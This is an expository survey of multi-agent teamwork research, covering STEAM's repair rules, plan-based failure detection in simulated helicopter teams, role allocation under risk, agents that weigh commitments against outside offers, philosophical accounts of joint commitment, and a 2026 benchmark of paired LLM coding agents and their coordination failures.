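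STEAM made the same choices whatever the penalty for replacing a scout. At the highest risk of failure, its transports replaced scouts too rarely when the penalty was low and too often when it was high. With a low penalty, it would have been better to replace a lost scout while another was still flying, but STEAM didn't do so, because the remaining scout could finish the job. STEAM came closest to the best policy at penalties in between, where the best policy happened to make about as many replacements.

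The locally optimal policy did better than STEAM in every version Nair and colleagues considered, and almost as well as the best possible policy. However, it needs far more calculation. STEAM's check takes time proportional to the number of agents, while the time for the locally optimal decision can grow exponentially with the length of the mission. Nair and colleagues interpreted STEAM's two criticality values as rough estimates of the team's future reward with and without a replacement. This interpretation gives some justification for STEAM's rule, and explains why the rule goes wrong when the loss from making a replacement is a large part of the calculation.

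A substitution that helps a team immediately can harm it much later. In *Towards Flexible Teamwork in Persistent Teams*, Tambe and Zhang (2000) found that general rules of teamwork could recommend actions that were best for the moment but caused serious problems for a team that had to stay together for a long time. They had agents estimate how each recommended action, and less or more demanding variations on it, would affect the team later.

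### Committing again after a repair

A repair ends one joint intention and starts another, and when the repair succeeds, the team has to take up the original operator again. Dutta, Jennings and Moreau (2005), in *Cooperative Information Sharing to Improve Distributed Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, object that STEAM makes all the members renew their joint commitments whenever they replan. In a large, widely distributed system that often has to replan, this could take enough messages and time to degrade the service. Jennings had encountered a similar delay in his own GRATE* teams.

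STEAM already avoids some of this overhead. After a repair, the pilots have just finished a team operator together and usually have one obvious next step, so by Tambe's rule they would normally go straight on without exchanging requests and confirmations. A subteam that can replace its own lost member doesn't involve the rest of the company. These shortcuts are safe only if everyone concerned knows about the repair, because a pilot that missed both the crash and the announcement may still be waiting for the old scout.

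Dutta and colleagues proposed that agents should learn to estimate one another's states instead. They tested this on a simulated wireless telephone network, where several agents in turn set aside bandwidth to connect a call. After each task, the agents that took part tell one another their current state, and each uses this information to make better choices next time. The agents can keep connecting calls without a system-wide agreement. Dutta and colleagues compared their method with other ways of routing calls but not with STEAM, so they didn't measure how much overhead the renewed commitments would add.

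Their method also suits telephone calls better than it suits a helicopter company. An agent with an outdated estimate may choose a poor route for one call, but it can correct the estimate after that call or a later one. A company that has lost its scout can't finish its task without first deciding whether to send another scout or go home, and it may get only one attempt.

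## Helicopters that fall out of step or are lost: detecting role failure and planning for it

STEAM's repair rules take effect only once a pilot knows that a teammate has failed, and they can use only the helicopters that are left. A company can therefore still fail because nobody notices a problem, or because it set out with too few scouts.

In *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, Kaminka and Tambe (2011; first published in 2000) describe a problem that nobody noticed in a team of a scout and two attackers. The attackers had to land at a waypoint while the scout flew ahead to look for the enemy. One attacker landed, but the other's sensor failed, so it didn't detect the waypoint and flew on towards the enemy with the scout.

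The faulty pilot had nothing to report, and each pilot assumed that the others were acting with it because it received no message to the contrary. Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of similar reports from the helicopter and soccer teams, and the agents hadn't noticed their own mistake in any of them. People watching the screen usually noticed quickly. They could see that one attacker had landed and the other hadn't, so the two couldn't be following the same plan.

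Constant radio contact was not practical, and radio communication sometimes caused the problem. In another run, an attacker missed the scout's call to join it and stayed at the waypoint indefinitely.

### Inferring a plan from a movement

Kaminka and Tambe had each pilot do what the human observers did. The pilot has a library of the plans that its teammates might be following. It compares each teammate's movements with what every plan would require, and keeps all the plans that fit. Four team plans matter in this example:

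| Team plan | Attackers | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| *Fly* the flight plan | fly | flies |
| *Wait* at the waypoint | land | flies ahead |
| *Halt* on orders from base | land | lands |
| *Join* the scout | fly | stops and hovers |

A helicopter's movement often fits more than one plan. An attacker on the ground may be waiting or halting, and a scout in the air may be carrying out the *fly* or *wait* plan.

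The pilot then compares its teammates' plans with its own, starting with the mission as a whole and working down through the team plans. Any difference between team plans counts as a failure of teamwork. The comparison stops at individual plans, which may differ between pilots.

In the example, the faulty attacker is still on *fly* when it sees the other one land. Landing doesn't fit *fly*, so the two must disagree. The faulty pilot can also work out that they disagree about whether they have reached the waypoint. Its teammate has just started to *wait* and presumably believes they have, because reaching the waypoint is the condition for starting that plan. The faulty pilot believes they haven't. It can adopt its teammate's belief and land, or discuss the disagreement with its teammate.

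This explanation is less reliable than the detection. In one test, the scout called the attackers to join it and both stayed on the ground. The scout correctly detected that they weren't joining it, but took them to be halting when they were waiting.

### One pilot keeping watch

When the movements fit several combinations of plans, Kaminka and Tambe's main rule is that the pilot chooses the combination in which the team agrees most. They measure agreement by dividing the number of agents by the number of different plans. Three pilots on *wait* score 3, two on *wait* and one on *halt* score 1.5, and three pilots on three different plans score 1. Like the drivers in the convoy, who trust each other, a pilot assumes that its teammates are still following the same plan as it is until their movements rule this out.

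A pilot using this rule never raises a false alarm, provided that it always includes its teammates' real plans among the possibilities. If everyone is on the same plan, full agreement is one of the possibilities, and the pilot will choose it. But the pilot can miss a failure. Suppose both attackers miss the waypoint and only the scout detects it. Each attacker sees the other attacker and the scout flying, so it assumes that all three are still on *fly*.

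The opposite rule, choosing the combination with the most disagreement, misses no disagreements but raises false alarms. Kaminka and Tambe tried both rules on the eight possible combinations of pilots detecting or missing the waypoint. The pilots end up on different plans in six of these and still agree in the other two, where they all detect the waypoint or all miss it.

| Who watches | Combination chosen | Failures missed (of 6) | False alarms (of 2) |
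|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker | Most agreement | 2 | 0 |
| One attacker | Most disagreement | 0 | 2 |
| The scout | Most agreement | 0 | 0 |

They also proved that no fixed rule based only on the degree of agreement lets a single observer always avoid both kinds of error. To an attacker on *fly*, a scout that is also on *fly* looks exactly like one that has moved on to *wait*, so whichever the attacker assumes, it will be wrong in one case.

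The attacker could apply both rules and ask its teammates only when the results differ. It would then have to ask in four of the eight cases, and it would need a working radio each time.

### Several pilots keeping watch

The scout made no mistakes in this test, but it would be a poor observer in other situations. Suppose the attackers are waiting on the ground when base orders everyone to halt, and the scout doesn't receive the order. The attackers stay where they are, so the scout sees nothing unusual, but they can see it flying on when it should have landed.

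Pilots can therefore make up for one another's blind spots. Kaminka and Tambe proved that if the members watch one another and each assumes the most agreement, at least one of them will notice whenever the team is divided between plans, and none will raise a false alarm. The proof needs four conditions:

- For any two team plans, at least one member must behave visibly differently in one than in the other. Kaminka and Tambe call such a member a *key agent*. The helicopters meet this condition because no two rows in the table of plans are the same.
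- Every member must watch all the key agents. It can ignore the rest, although in this company all three helicopters are key agents.
- Each observer must always include a teammate's real plan among the possibilities.
- The whole team must be meant to follow the same team plans. The proof doesn't cover teams whose subteams have different ones.

The second condition is hard to meet for helicopters that hide behind ridges, and Kaminka and Tambe were looking for ways to relax it. The proof also guarantees only that one member will notice. That member may still have to tell the others, so a broken radio can keep the team divided.

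Comparing plans also doesn't reveal a problem if the whole team is stuck on the same plan. If the scout never finds the enemy, all three pilots stay on *wait* and their plans still match. To detect individual errors, pilots need to compare their actions instead. In one run, three pilots agreed on the team plan, but one had misread its orders and hovered over the base while the others left. That pilot detected the problem by comparing its own flying with that of a teammate in the same role. A difference in flying is weaker evidence of failure than a difference in team plans, because two pilots in the same role may have good reasons to fly differently.

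Kaminka and Tambe also compared players' plans in records of their soccer matches to measure how long a subteam took to agree again after one of its players changed plan. The players around the goal in the 1997 team took an average of 32.8 time steps without messages and 5.8 with them. For the 1998 team, the averages were 13.3 and 3.7. Messages shortened the 1998 team's disagreements but made no significant difference to its scores, so brief disagreements may not have harmed that team much.

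### Repairs in a team that has to last

Once a company has noticed a loss, the best repair may depend on its later missions. A team with a single mission can use its last spare pilot as a scout, but a team that flies again tomorrow may need to keep that pilot in reserve. For such *persistent* teams, Tambe and Zhang's agents estimate the later effects of a repair with a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each state an action could lead to. An agent can stop the calculation whenever it has to act and use the best answer found so far.

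*Towards Flexible Task & Team Maintenance* (Yakir, Kaminka and Cohenov-Slapak, 2006) pointed out that agents built on STEAM could not do this reasoning while carrying out a task, so they had to maintain the team separately from the mission. It also noted that Tambe and Zhang treated a team's persistence separately from that of its members. A team may outlast the agents that first joined it, or last only briefly while its members carry on.

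An agent drops a persistent goal once it believes the goal has been achieved, so the definition doesn't fit the continuing task of keeping a team in working order very well. Yakir and colleagues describe an extension by Kumar, Cohen and Levesque called a *persistent maintenance goal*. Whenever the agent believes that a condition is false, it takes on the goal of making it true, and it keeps doing this until it believes that the condition is impossible to maintain or that the reason for it has gone. For example, a company committed to keeping two scouts available would look for a new one after every loss, and finding one would not end its commitment.

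### How many scouts to send

A company can also prepare for losses before it takes off. *Hybrid BDI-POMDP Framework for Multiagent Teaming* (2005), by Nair and Tambe, looks for the best initial division of roles. Their model is related to the one used for the escort and the transport. In it, an agent takes on a role through a *role-taking* action, such as joining a scouting team, and does the role's work through *role-execution* actions, such as flying forward. Its current role determines which role-execution actions are available. A transport can become a scout, but not the reverse.

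In their test mission, helicopters must carry cargo through enemy territory by one of three routes. Route 1 is the longest and safest, and route 3 is the shortest and most dangerous. In each time step, a scout has a 10 per cent chance of being lost on route 1, 15 per cent on route 2 and 20 per cent on route 3, though scouts are safer in larger groups. The transports wait at base until a scout has cleared a route. If a scout crashes, a waiting transport has a 96 to 98 per cent chance of seeing it, depending on the route.

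There are 84 ways to divide six identical helicopters between transport and the three scouting teams. STEAM's AND and OR constraints don't help much with this choice. The mission needs both scouts and waiting transports (AND), and at least one cleared route (OR), but one scout satisfies these constraints as well as five. They also don't distinguish between one scout on route 3 with five transports, and three scouts (two on route 1 and one on route 2) with three transports.

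The paper gives sample rewards of 75 for a transport that arrives and 5 for a scout, and sample penalties of 50 for a lost helicopter and 10 for a change of role. If each arrival counts once and speed doesn't matter, the two allocations compare as follows:

| What happens | One scout, five transports | Three scouts, three transports |
|---|---|---|
| No losses | 5 + 5 × 75 = 380 | 3 × 5 + 3 × 75 = 240 |
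| One scout crashes | 5 + 4 × 75 − 50 − 10 = 245 | 2 × 5 + 3 × 75 − 50 = 185 |
| Two scouts crash, one after the other | 5 + 3 × 75 − 100 − 20 = 110 | 5 + 3 × 75 − 100 = 130 |
| One scout crashes and no transport notices | −50 | 185 |

In the first allocation, a transport has to replace any scout that crashes, so each crash also takes cargo away from the mission. If nobody notices the crash, the transports never leave. In the second allocation, the remaining scouts can carry on.

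The better choice depends on how likely these events are. If route 3 took four steps to cross, for instance, a lone scout would have a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴) of getting through. Nair and Tambe found that the best division of six helicopters included five transports if losses were impossible, four at one level of risk, and three at a higher level.

To find the best allocation, their program groups the possibilities by the number of scouts and calculates an upper limit on the reward for each group. It starts with the most promising group, and can discard any other group whose upper limit is below the reward of an allocation it has already evaluated. In their example, it first evaluated the allocations with one scout and could then discard 65 of the 84 possibilities. After evaluating those with two scouts, it could discard the rest. It evaluated only nine allocations in full and chose two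 scouts on route 1 and four transports.

The search covers only the initial allocation. Replacements during the mission still follow STEAM's rule, so the program finds the best initial allocation for a team that uses this rule, even where a different rule would be better.

### How the planned allocations performed

Nair and Tambe compared their method with two simpler ones. One ignored the risk of losing scouts. The other considered that risk but assumed that every helicopter could see everything. With six helicopters, the methods chose these allocations:

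| Method | Scouts | Transports |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores losses | One on route 3 | 5 |
| Considers losses, assumes everyone sees everything | Two on route 1 | 4 |
| Considers losses and limited visibility | Two on route 1, one on route 2 | 3 |

Nair and Tambe explained that the third scout protected against crashes that the transports fail to notice. On average, their method got the most transports to the destination, and the method that ignored losses got the fewest. But they no longer had access to the helicopter simulator and calculated these results with the same model that their program had used to choose its allocations, which gave their method an advantage.

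Their second test, a simulated city with two fires, was more independent because they ran the chosen allocations in a separate simulator. The program first had to divide five fire engines between the fires. After the engines reported how many of the five trapped civilians were at each fire, it had to divide five ambulances. For comparison, three researchers who knew the simulator chose their own allocations without a time limit.

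When every division of the civilians was equally likely, an average of 1.95 died under the program's allocation. One researcher averaged 2.55 deaths, while another did almost as well as the program. In a second version, four civilians were usually at the first fire and one at the second. The program's allocation then averaged 1.54 deaths, compared with 1.98 when the program assumed full visibility and 3.52 with the method the group had used in a 2001 competition. When four civilians were at the first fire, all three researchers sent four ambulances there and one to the second fire, where a single ambulance could not save the remaining civilian. The program sent three ambulances to the first fire and two to the second.

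These results support planning with probabilities, but not planning for lost teammates in particular, because no fire engine or ambulance could fail in this test.

### What the probabilities cost

The AND and OR constraints only require a designer to know which roles the plan needs. Nair and Tambe's model also needs estimates of how likely each action is to succeed, what each agent will see, and how much each outcome is worth. The team plan shows which facts to include, but the numbers have to come from experts or simulations. The helicopter model also leaves out any penalty for sending messages.

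The calculations are demanding too. Finding the best way for agents to take and change roles throughout a mission is among the hardest problems in NEXP, even if the designer has already fixed what an agent does in each role. Nair and Tambe made the problem manageable by searching only the initial allocations and by three further shortcuts:

- They had the program track only the beliefs that affect a decision, such as whether the last scout has crashed, instead of everything each agent has seen. With seven helicopters this was 12 times faster. Without it, the program could not deal with more than seven in a day.
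- Discarding whole groups of allocations made the search another 16 times faster with eight helicopters.
- Calculating the groups' upper limits as if no helicopter could crash made it a further 47 times faster with ten.

In the worst case, the program can't discard any group and has to evaluate every allocation anyway.

In the helicopter model, errors of 5 to 10 per cent in the input numbers generally made no difference. With a 25 per cent error in the risk on route 1, the program's allocation still got an average of 2.55 transports through, compared with 2.00 for the method that ignored losses. Errors did more harm in the fire test. When Nair and Tambe overstated the chance of fire spreading by 20 per cent or more, the program concentrated on one of the two fires, and as many civilians died as with the 2001 competition method.

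## A better offer from outside: leaving a team while its goal still stands

Unlike a crashed scout, some team members could carry on but would gain by doing something else. *Intention Reconciliation in the Context of Teamwork* (Sullivan, Glass and colleagues, 1999) gives the example of a student on a university's computer support team who has agreed to upgrade an operating system. A friend offers the student a ticket to a Nobel Prize winner's lecture at the same hour. The upgrade isn't done, it is still possible, and the team still needs it, so none of the three standard reasons for dropping a joint commitment applies.

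The 1990 definition implies that a student who goes to the lecture never had a joint commitment to break, as it does for the driver who leaves without telling her partner. It therefore can't describe a member who is committed and then tempted away.

### Plans made of individual intentions

SharedPlans, the main computational alternative to joint-intention theory, does allow for such a member. Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner proposed it in 1990 to explain how two people collaborate in a conversation. Their version covered only activities that divide directly into one-person actions. It committed neither partner to the other's success, and it dealt poorly with partners who don't yet know how to do the whole job. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, rebuilt the theory to remove these limits.

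In their main example, Kate and Dan agree to cook dinner. Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. They have a complete SharedPlan when three things hold:

- They mutually believe in a *recipe*, a set of steps that would produce the dinner.
- Each intends that the two of them make the dinner, and that the other succeed in his or her part.
- Kate has a plan for the appetizer, Dan has one for the lasagna, and they share one for the dessert.

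The theory distinguishes intending *to* do something from intending *that* something happen. Dan intends to make the lasagna, so he has to work out how and eventually do it. He can only intend that Kate make the appetizer, because that is her action. That intention gives him a reason to help her and prevents him from adopting any intention he believes conflicts with it, but he doesn't have to plan her cooking. If they both need the same pan at the same time, he has to consider doing something about it, such as telling her.

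For much of the evening their plan will be *partial*. Kate may have decided on mushroom puffs without choosing a recipe, or the two may not have settled who does a step. They need agreed ways of choosing recipes and assigning steps, and they can hire an outsider for a step neither wants. If Dan gives up on the lasagna, the plan becomes more partial, and they can look for another cook or another dish. STEAM's treatment of unfilled roles comes from this part of the theory.

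### Why Dan would tell Kate

In joint-intention theory, the duty to inform is part of the commitment. In SharedPlans, a member informs the others only as a means to something else it intends. Suppose Dan finds that he can't make the lasagna:

1. He drops his intention to make it.
2. He still intends that he and Kate make dinner, but he now believes that they won't unless something changes.
3. By one of the theory's axioms, an agent in this position considers any action of its own that would help.
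4. Telling Kate would help, because she could suggest another main course. He therefore considers telling her, and does so unless this conflicts with something else he intends.

The third step only requires Dan to consider sending a message, so he can weigh the drawbacks against the harm of staying silent, much as Tambe's pilots did.

Suppose Dan could make the lasagna but a friend offers him a concert ticket, and he gives up on the dinner altogether. He no longer intends that they make it, so the derivation stops at the second step. He will tell Kate only if some other intention requires it. For example, he may want her to cook with him again and believe that she won't if he leaves without telling her. Grosz and Kraus accepted this consequence: "Some people communicate in such situations; others do not." They added that designers can build agents of either kind.

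SharedPlans can thus describe Dan's departure, but it doesn't guarantee that Kate will hear of it. Joint-intention theory does guarantee it, but only by not counting people like Dan as committed. Neither theory provides a way for Dan to decide whether the concert is worth leaving for.

### What it costs to default

Grosz, Kraus and their students built a simulator called SPIRE (SharedPlans Intention Reconciliation Experiments) to study that decision. *Intention reconciliation* is their term for choosing between an existing commitment and a new option that conflicts with it.

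In the standard set-up, twelve agents run a computer network for 52 weeks. Each week has 40 time slots with ten tasks in each, and each task is worth between 5 and 100 units of income. A scheduler assigns these 400 tasks. Randomly chosen agents then receive 250 to 350 outside offers a week, each clashing with an assigned task. The offers are worth between 100 and 195 units, so they almost always pay more than the task.

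An agent that accepts an offer *defaults* on its task. If another agent is free, it takes over. The default has two consequences:

- *A shared cost.* All twelve agents split a charge of about 109. If nobody is free to take over, the charge rises by four times the value of the task.
- *A lower rank.* The agent loses 1 point of rank if somebody replaces it and 5 if nobody does. The effect of past deductions halves each week. Ten tasks per agent go out in order of rank, so that the most reliable agents get the most valuable ones, and the scheduler assigns the rest at random.

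With these charges, an agent that leaves a task worth 50 for an offer worth 150 does well in the short term whether or not somebody replaces it, but the effect on the team as a whole is very different:

| | Agent's income now | Whole team's income |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays | 50 | 50 |
| Agent leaves, another takes over | 150 − 9 = 141 | 150 + 50 − 109 = 91 |
| Agent leaves, nobody takes over | 150 − 26 = 124 | 150 − 309 = −159 |

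Sullivan and colleagues first tested the case where rank had no effect on the tasks an agent received. The agents accepted over 90 per cent of the offers. The team's income from its own tasks, after charges, was about −2.7 times what it would have earned without any defaults. Individual agents also lost money, even with their outside earnings. Each had counted its share of the charge for its own default, but not what it would have to pay for other agents' defaults.

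When the scheduler assigned ten or more tasks per agent by rank, defaults fell sharply. The agents then earned slightly more than if they had done all their assigned tasks. They stayed because leaving would reduce their later income, as they had no loyalty to the team in this experiment.

### A conscience with an adjustable weight

Glass and Grosz (2003), in *Socially Conscious Decision-Making*, gave the agents a second reason to stay. Each agent keeps a private score of "brownie points", which measures how good a team member it considers itself to be. Nobody else sees the score, and it has no direct effect on income. It changes with every offer:

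```
if the agent stays:    points + offer / task
if the agent leaves:   points − task² / offer
```

Here *offer* and *task* are the values of the offer and the task. An agent gains most when it refuses a valuable offer to keep a minor task, and loses most when it abandons an important task for a poor offer.

To combine brownie points with money, the agent divides each by the larger of its values under the two options, so the better option for each scores 1. It then takes a weighted average of the two scores. The weight on brownie points, from 0 to 1, measures the agent's *social consciousness*.

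The next table continues the example of the task worth 50 and the offer worth 150, with a replacement available. The agent's 200 points and its expected income from ranked tasks (900 a week if it stays, 880 if it leaves) are invented. Glass and Grosz had agents discount each future week by a factor of 0.8, so income over an indefinite future is worth 4 times one week's income.

| | Stay | Leave |
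|---|---|---|
| Income now | 50 | 141 |
| Expected future income | 3,600 | 3,520 |
| Money score | 3,650 / 3,661 = 0.997 | 1 |
| Brownie points | 203 | 183.3 |
| Points score | 1 | 183.3 / 203 = 0.903 |

The agent leaves if the weight is 0, but a weight of 0.1 is enough to make it stay, since staying then scores 0.997 and leaving scores 0.990.

Glass and Grosz averaged 30 runs for each setting. As they raised the weight, agents defaulted less and the team earned steadily more from its own tasks. Total income, which includes the outside offers, peaked at a weight of about 0.3 and then fell, although the difference between 0.3 and the nearest settings was within the margin of error. Glass and Grosz had expected the peak to be near 1. Very conscientious agents were refusing offers valuable enough to make up for all the harm that leaving would do.

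With fewer tasks in each time slot, social consciousness made even less difference to total income. With two tasks per slot, all weights from 0.1 to 0.7 gave roughly the same total. Total income appeared to be highest at a weight of 0, though agents with no conscience also defaulted most and earned the team least from its own tasks. In the earlier experiments, somebody was almost always free to take over with four or six tasks per slot, whereas with ten nobody was free for 40 per cent of the offers. This may partly explain the result, because a default that somebody else covers can raise the total, as in the example.

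Glass and Grosz could not explain why behaviour changed so abruptly between brownie-point weights of 0 and 0.1. The way they combined the scores may have contributed. Most of an agent's expected income is the same whether it stays or leaves, so its two money scores are nearly equal, and even a small weight on brownie points can determine whether it stays.

They concluded that designers should build agents that occasionally abandon a commitment, and can set the weight according to how much they mind defaults. But this conclusion depends on SPIRE's scheduler, which is notified of every default at once and looks for a replacement, so no teammate ever waits for an agent that has silently left. The experiments therefore don't measure the effects of leaving without telling anyone.

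### When the end is in sight

When the agents knew that the work would stop after week 52, they defaulted noticeably more often from about week 41 than agents with no known end date. In the last week they defaulted nearly three times as often. A lower rank matters little to an agent near the end because it can only affect the agent for a few more weeks.

Glass and Grosz therefore advised designers not to let agents know exactly how long their group will last. This advice is hard to follow for a team that uses an expiry date to end its commitment when messages may not get through. The date works because everyone knows it in advance, but that knowledge also weakens the members' reasons to stay as the date approaches. An expiry date is safer for agents that follow the definition of joint commitment than for agents that calculate whether to stay.

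### Free riders

In the tests above, all the agents gave the same weight to conscience. Sullivan, Grosz and Kraus (2000), in *Intention Reconciliation by Collaborative Agents*, tested groups of 60 in which some agents gave brownie points, which represent conscience, a weight of 0.4 and others ignored them. The agents that ignored brownie points defaulted more and earned slightly more individually, but contributed less to the group's tasks. Everyone in the group paid an equal share of the charges for these defaults.

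In another test, the agents differed in how much they cared about future income. Those that cared less again earned more, and their advantage grew as they became rarer, because their more reliable teammates kept the shared charges low. But a group made up only of the agents that cared most about the future earned less per member than a group that cared moderately, because its members hardly ever defaulted and so missed even the best offers.

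The free riders' advantage depended on a large supply of offers. When Sullivan and colleagues reduced the offers to 10 per cent of the number of tasks, and 11 in 12 agents used brownie points, those agents earned 0.950 on the normalized scale and the agents without a conscience earned 0.935. A designer who controls every agent can avoid free riding by making them all similarly responsible. If the agents have different owners, each owner may be tempted to make their own agent slightly less responsible.

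### Two people out for a walk

SPIRE agents never ask their teammates for permission to leave. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks that people who are acting together normally have to.

In *Walking Together* (Gilbert, 1990), Jack and Sue are out for a walk when Jack starts to draw ahead. Sue may call out to him impatiently, and both understand that she is entitled to. Gilbert argues that this entitlement requires more than each wanting to walk beside the other and both knowing this. Even if they tell each other what they want, Sue can only predict that Jack will slow down, and she has no standing to complain if he doesn't.

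Gilbert answers that Jack and Sue have each openly expressed willingness to pursue the goal as one body. This binds them both at the same moment, and neither can release themselves alone. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, José is walking to the bank with Marta when he announces that he is going home. Marta may feel that he should have obtained her agreement first, a requirement Gilbert calls *concurrence*. But José may be morally justified in leaving without it, and if he becomes unable to walk, he would normally just say so.

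The commitment can last even after everyone has stopped wanting to fulfil it. *Intuitions about joint commitment* quotes Gilbert's case of Ned, who has privately given up on hiking to the top of a hill but hasn't yet told his companion. When they meet Pam, the companion tells her they intend to reach the top. Gilbert thinks this is true, because Ned could not cancel their intention by himself.

Bratman builds shared intention out of the interlocking intentions of individuals. Each person intends that they act together, partly through the other's intention, and that their detailed plans fit together. Each also responds to what the other does, and keeps their own intention only if the other keeps theirs. Grosz and Kraus designed SharedPlans to meet Bratman's earlier conditions for cooperation, using individual intentions in much the same way.

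Replying to Gilbert in *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, Bratman agrees that people who act together usually owe each other something, but denies that these obligations are part of the shared intention itself. Suppose Marta and José agree to walk to the bank while each secretly plans to stop halfway. For Gilbert, getting to the bank is still their collective goal. Bratman objects that their actual intentions explain why the walk will break down, not why it would succeed. José may have wronged Marta by giving her a false assurance, but showing this takes a separate moral argument.

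Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, finds Gilbert's view appealing but sides with Bratman, because what remains in such cases is mainly a binding, promise-like commitment. Bratman's view seems right for predicting what a team will do, since a teammate who knew that Ned had given up would be foolish to plan on his reaching the top. Gilbert's account is more useful for deciding whether Ned's companion has grounds for complaint.

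### Writing the exit into the commitment

Joint-intention theory can express part of this dispute through the irrelevance condition, *q*, the stated reason for holding the goal. Gilbert herself describes a walk with an agreed exit. Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue, and they walk along together "as long as that suits them both". Patty can stop whenever she likes, and Fred has no complaint. In the version of the theory that covers irrelevance, different choices of *q* give different rules for leaving:

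| Reason for continuing, *q* | What releases the walkers |
|---|---|
| "It still suits both of us" | One tells the other that it no longer does |
| "Neither of us has had an offer worth more than 100" | One tells the other about such an offer |
| "We have not agreed to stop" | Both agree to stop |

In each case, the walkers are free once they mutually believe that *q* is false. In the third version, José can't make *q* false by himself, so the formula reproduces Gilbert's rule about release. In the first, Patty only needs to give notice.

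The condition can also express the interdependence in Bratman's account. José can have a persistent goal of walking to the bank with Marta, with "Marta still intends this" as its *q*, and Marta can have the matching goal. But these two individual goals give neither of them a duty to inform the other, and any doubt about the other's intention could end the walk, as it did for the convoy whose drivers had only individual intentions. Bratman can appeal to ordinary moral obligations here, since José may keep walking because he knows that Marta is relying on him.

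No choice of *q* gives Marta the standing to rebuke José. On Gilbert's account, if he leaves without her agreement, the joint commitment is still in force and he is failing to honour it. In joint-intention theory, his leaving means that the commitment never existed, whatever *q* was. The formula also cannot describe Ned, who has no permitted reason for giving up the goal and is not trying to tell anyone. Singh's commitments, which a debtor owes to a creditor, are closer to what Gilbert wants.

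A better-offer clause also releases too many people in a larger team. When *q* fails, it fails for everyone, so one student's lecture ticket would dissolve the whole computer support team's commitment to maintaining the network. In SPIRE and SharedPlans, the student's departure leaves only the upgrade unassigned. To get the same result with joint commitments, a designer would have to let the student give up the role while the team kept its goal and looked for a substitute, as STEAM does after a crash.

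## Two coding agents on one program: teamwork without a teamwork model

GRATE* and STEAM have explicit rules for what a member must do for its team. Coding agents built on large language models usually have no such rules. They can write programs and message each other in plain English, but they have no built-in definition of a joint commitment. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two such agents work together on the same program.

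### The tasks

CooperBench has 652 tasks, based on 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents start from identical copies of a program. Each agent has to add one feature and sees only the description of that feature. The two features can coexist in one program, but they usually affect the same code. In 77 per cent of the tasks, the researchers' own solutions for the two features conflicted.

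The agents work on separate copies of the program, so neither can see the other's edits. They can message each other at any time, and each message appears in the recipient's prompt before its next step. When both have finished, the test software merges their changes, using a small language model to resolve trivial conflicts. It then runs hidden tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if the merged program passes them all.

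The prompt told the agents to share their plans early, give exact line numbers and send a final status message before stopping. They therefore had a duty to inform when they stopped work, regardless of what they had discovered before then. The prompt did not tell them to report changed plans or promises they could not keep.

### Success alone and in pairs

For comparison, Khatua and colleagues gave both features to a single agent. The percentages below come from their counts of successful tasks:

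| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Larger teams did worse still. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four.

The single agent had two advantages: it did not need to coordinate, and it could read both descriptions. Agents in a pair had to share that information through messages, and some models spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating. Yet when Khatua and colleagues removed the message tool, the average success rate across the five models hardly changed, at 17.6 per cent without messages and 17.1 per cent with them.

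Messages helped agents avoid editing the same lines. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 20.4 per cent of tasks with messages and 13.9 per cent without. But the test software could resolve many of the remaining conflicts automatically, for example by keeping both agents' lines. After this step, the pairs succeeded in 27.9 per cent of tasks with or without messages.

### How the pairs failed

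Khatua and colleagues used GPT-5 to label the main symptom in each failed run. Its labels matched those of human experts in 48 of the 50 runs checked.

| Symptom | Share |
|---|---|
| Both agents built the same thing | 33.2% |
| The agents chose incompatible designs | 29.7% |
| Messages repeated old information | 14.7% |
| A direct question went unanswered | 8.7% |
| An agent made a claim its partner could not check | 4.3% |
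| A change that an agent said it had made was missing | 3.7% |
| Four rarer problems, such as using an outdated interface | 5.6% |

To find the causes, they read 50 failed runs themselves and sorted them into three groups:

- *Expectation* (42 per cent). One agent clearly said what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if it were not doing it.
- *Commitment* (32 per cent). An agent did not do what it had promised.
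- *Communication* (26 per cent). The agents did not convey their intentions or status, or did not answer each other's questions.

A duty to inform applies most directly to the communication failures. In an expectation failure, the agent has already told its partner, but the partner doesn't act on the message. In one run, an agent renamed the function `edit_file` to `edit_files`, made it accept a list of files, and told its partner. The partner replied that it would continue from the version it could see. After the merge, the program passed a list to code that expected a single file name.

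The commitment failures are harder to classify. An agent that knows it has broken a promise should tell its partner, but one that mistakenly thinks it has kept the promise will report success. For example, one agent promised to add two parameters to a piece of code and later reported that it had added both. One parameter was missing from the merged program, and the tests failed.

### A default value that nobody confirmed

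Khatua and colleagues describe one failure in detail. It involves Jinja, a library for filling in templates such as web pages. Jinja's `groupby` function sorts items into groups, for example users by city. Agent 1 had to add a `case_sensitive` option, turned off by default so that "CA" and "ca" would count as the same group. Agent 2 had to add a `reverse` option for listing the groups in descending order. Leaving out the type labels, the merged function should have begun like this:

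```
def sync_do_groupby(environment, value, attribute, default=None,
                    case_sensitive=False, reverse=False)
```

The agents exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words. The last column of the table applies the rules of joint-intention theory and STEAM to the run, an analysis that Khatua and colleagues did not do.

| What happened | Did an agent have a change to report? |
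|---|---|
| Agent 1 said that it would edit lines 1161–1230 and that the two options would go in together | No, this was a proposal |
| Agent 2 agreed to wait for Agent 1 to finish | No, the plan was unchanged |
| Agent 1 told Agent 2 to put `reverse` immediately after `case_sensitive` | No, this was an instruction for the next step |
| Agent 2 put both options in its own version, to avoid a conflict | Yes, it had taken over part of Agent 1's role |
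| Agent 2 sent a status message that gave the default as `case_sensitive=True` | This was the report it owed, but the value was wrong |
| Neither agent questioned the value, and the task failed | Yes, if Agent 1 had noticed the mistake |

A rule requiring agents to report changes would not have been enough here, because Agent 2 did report what it had done. Agent 1 could have a duty to object only once it believed something was wrong.

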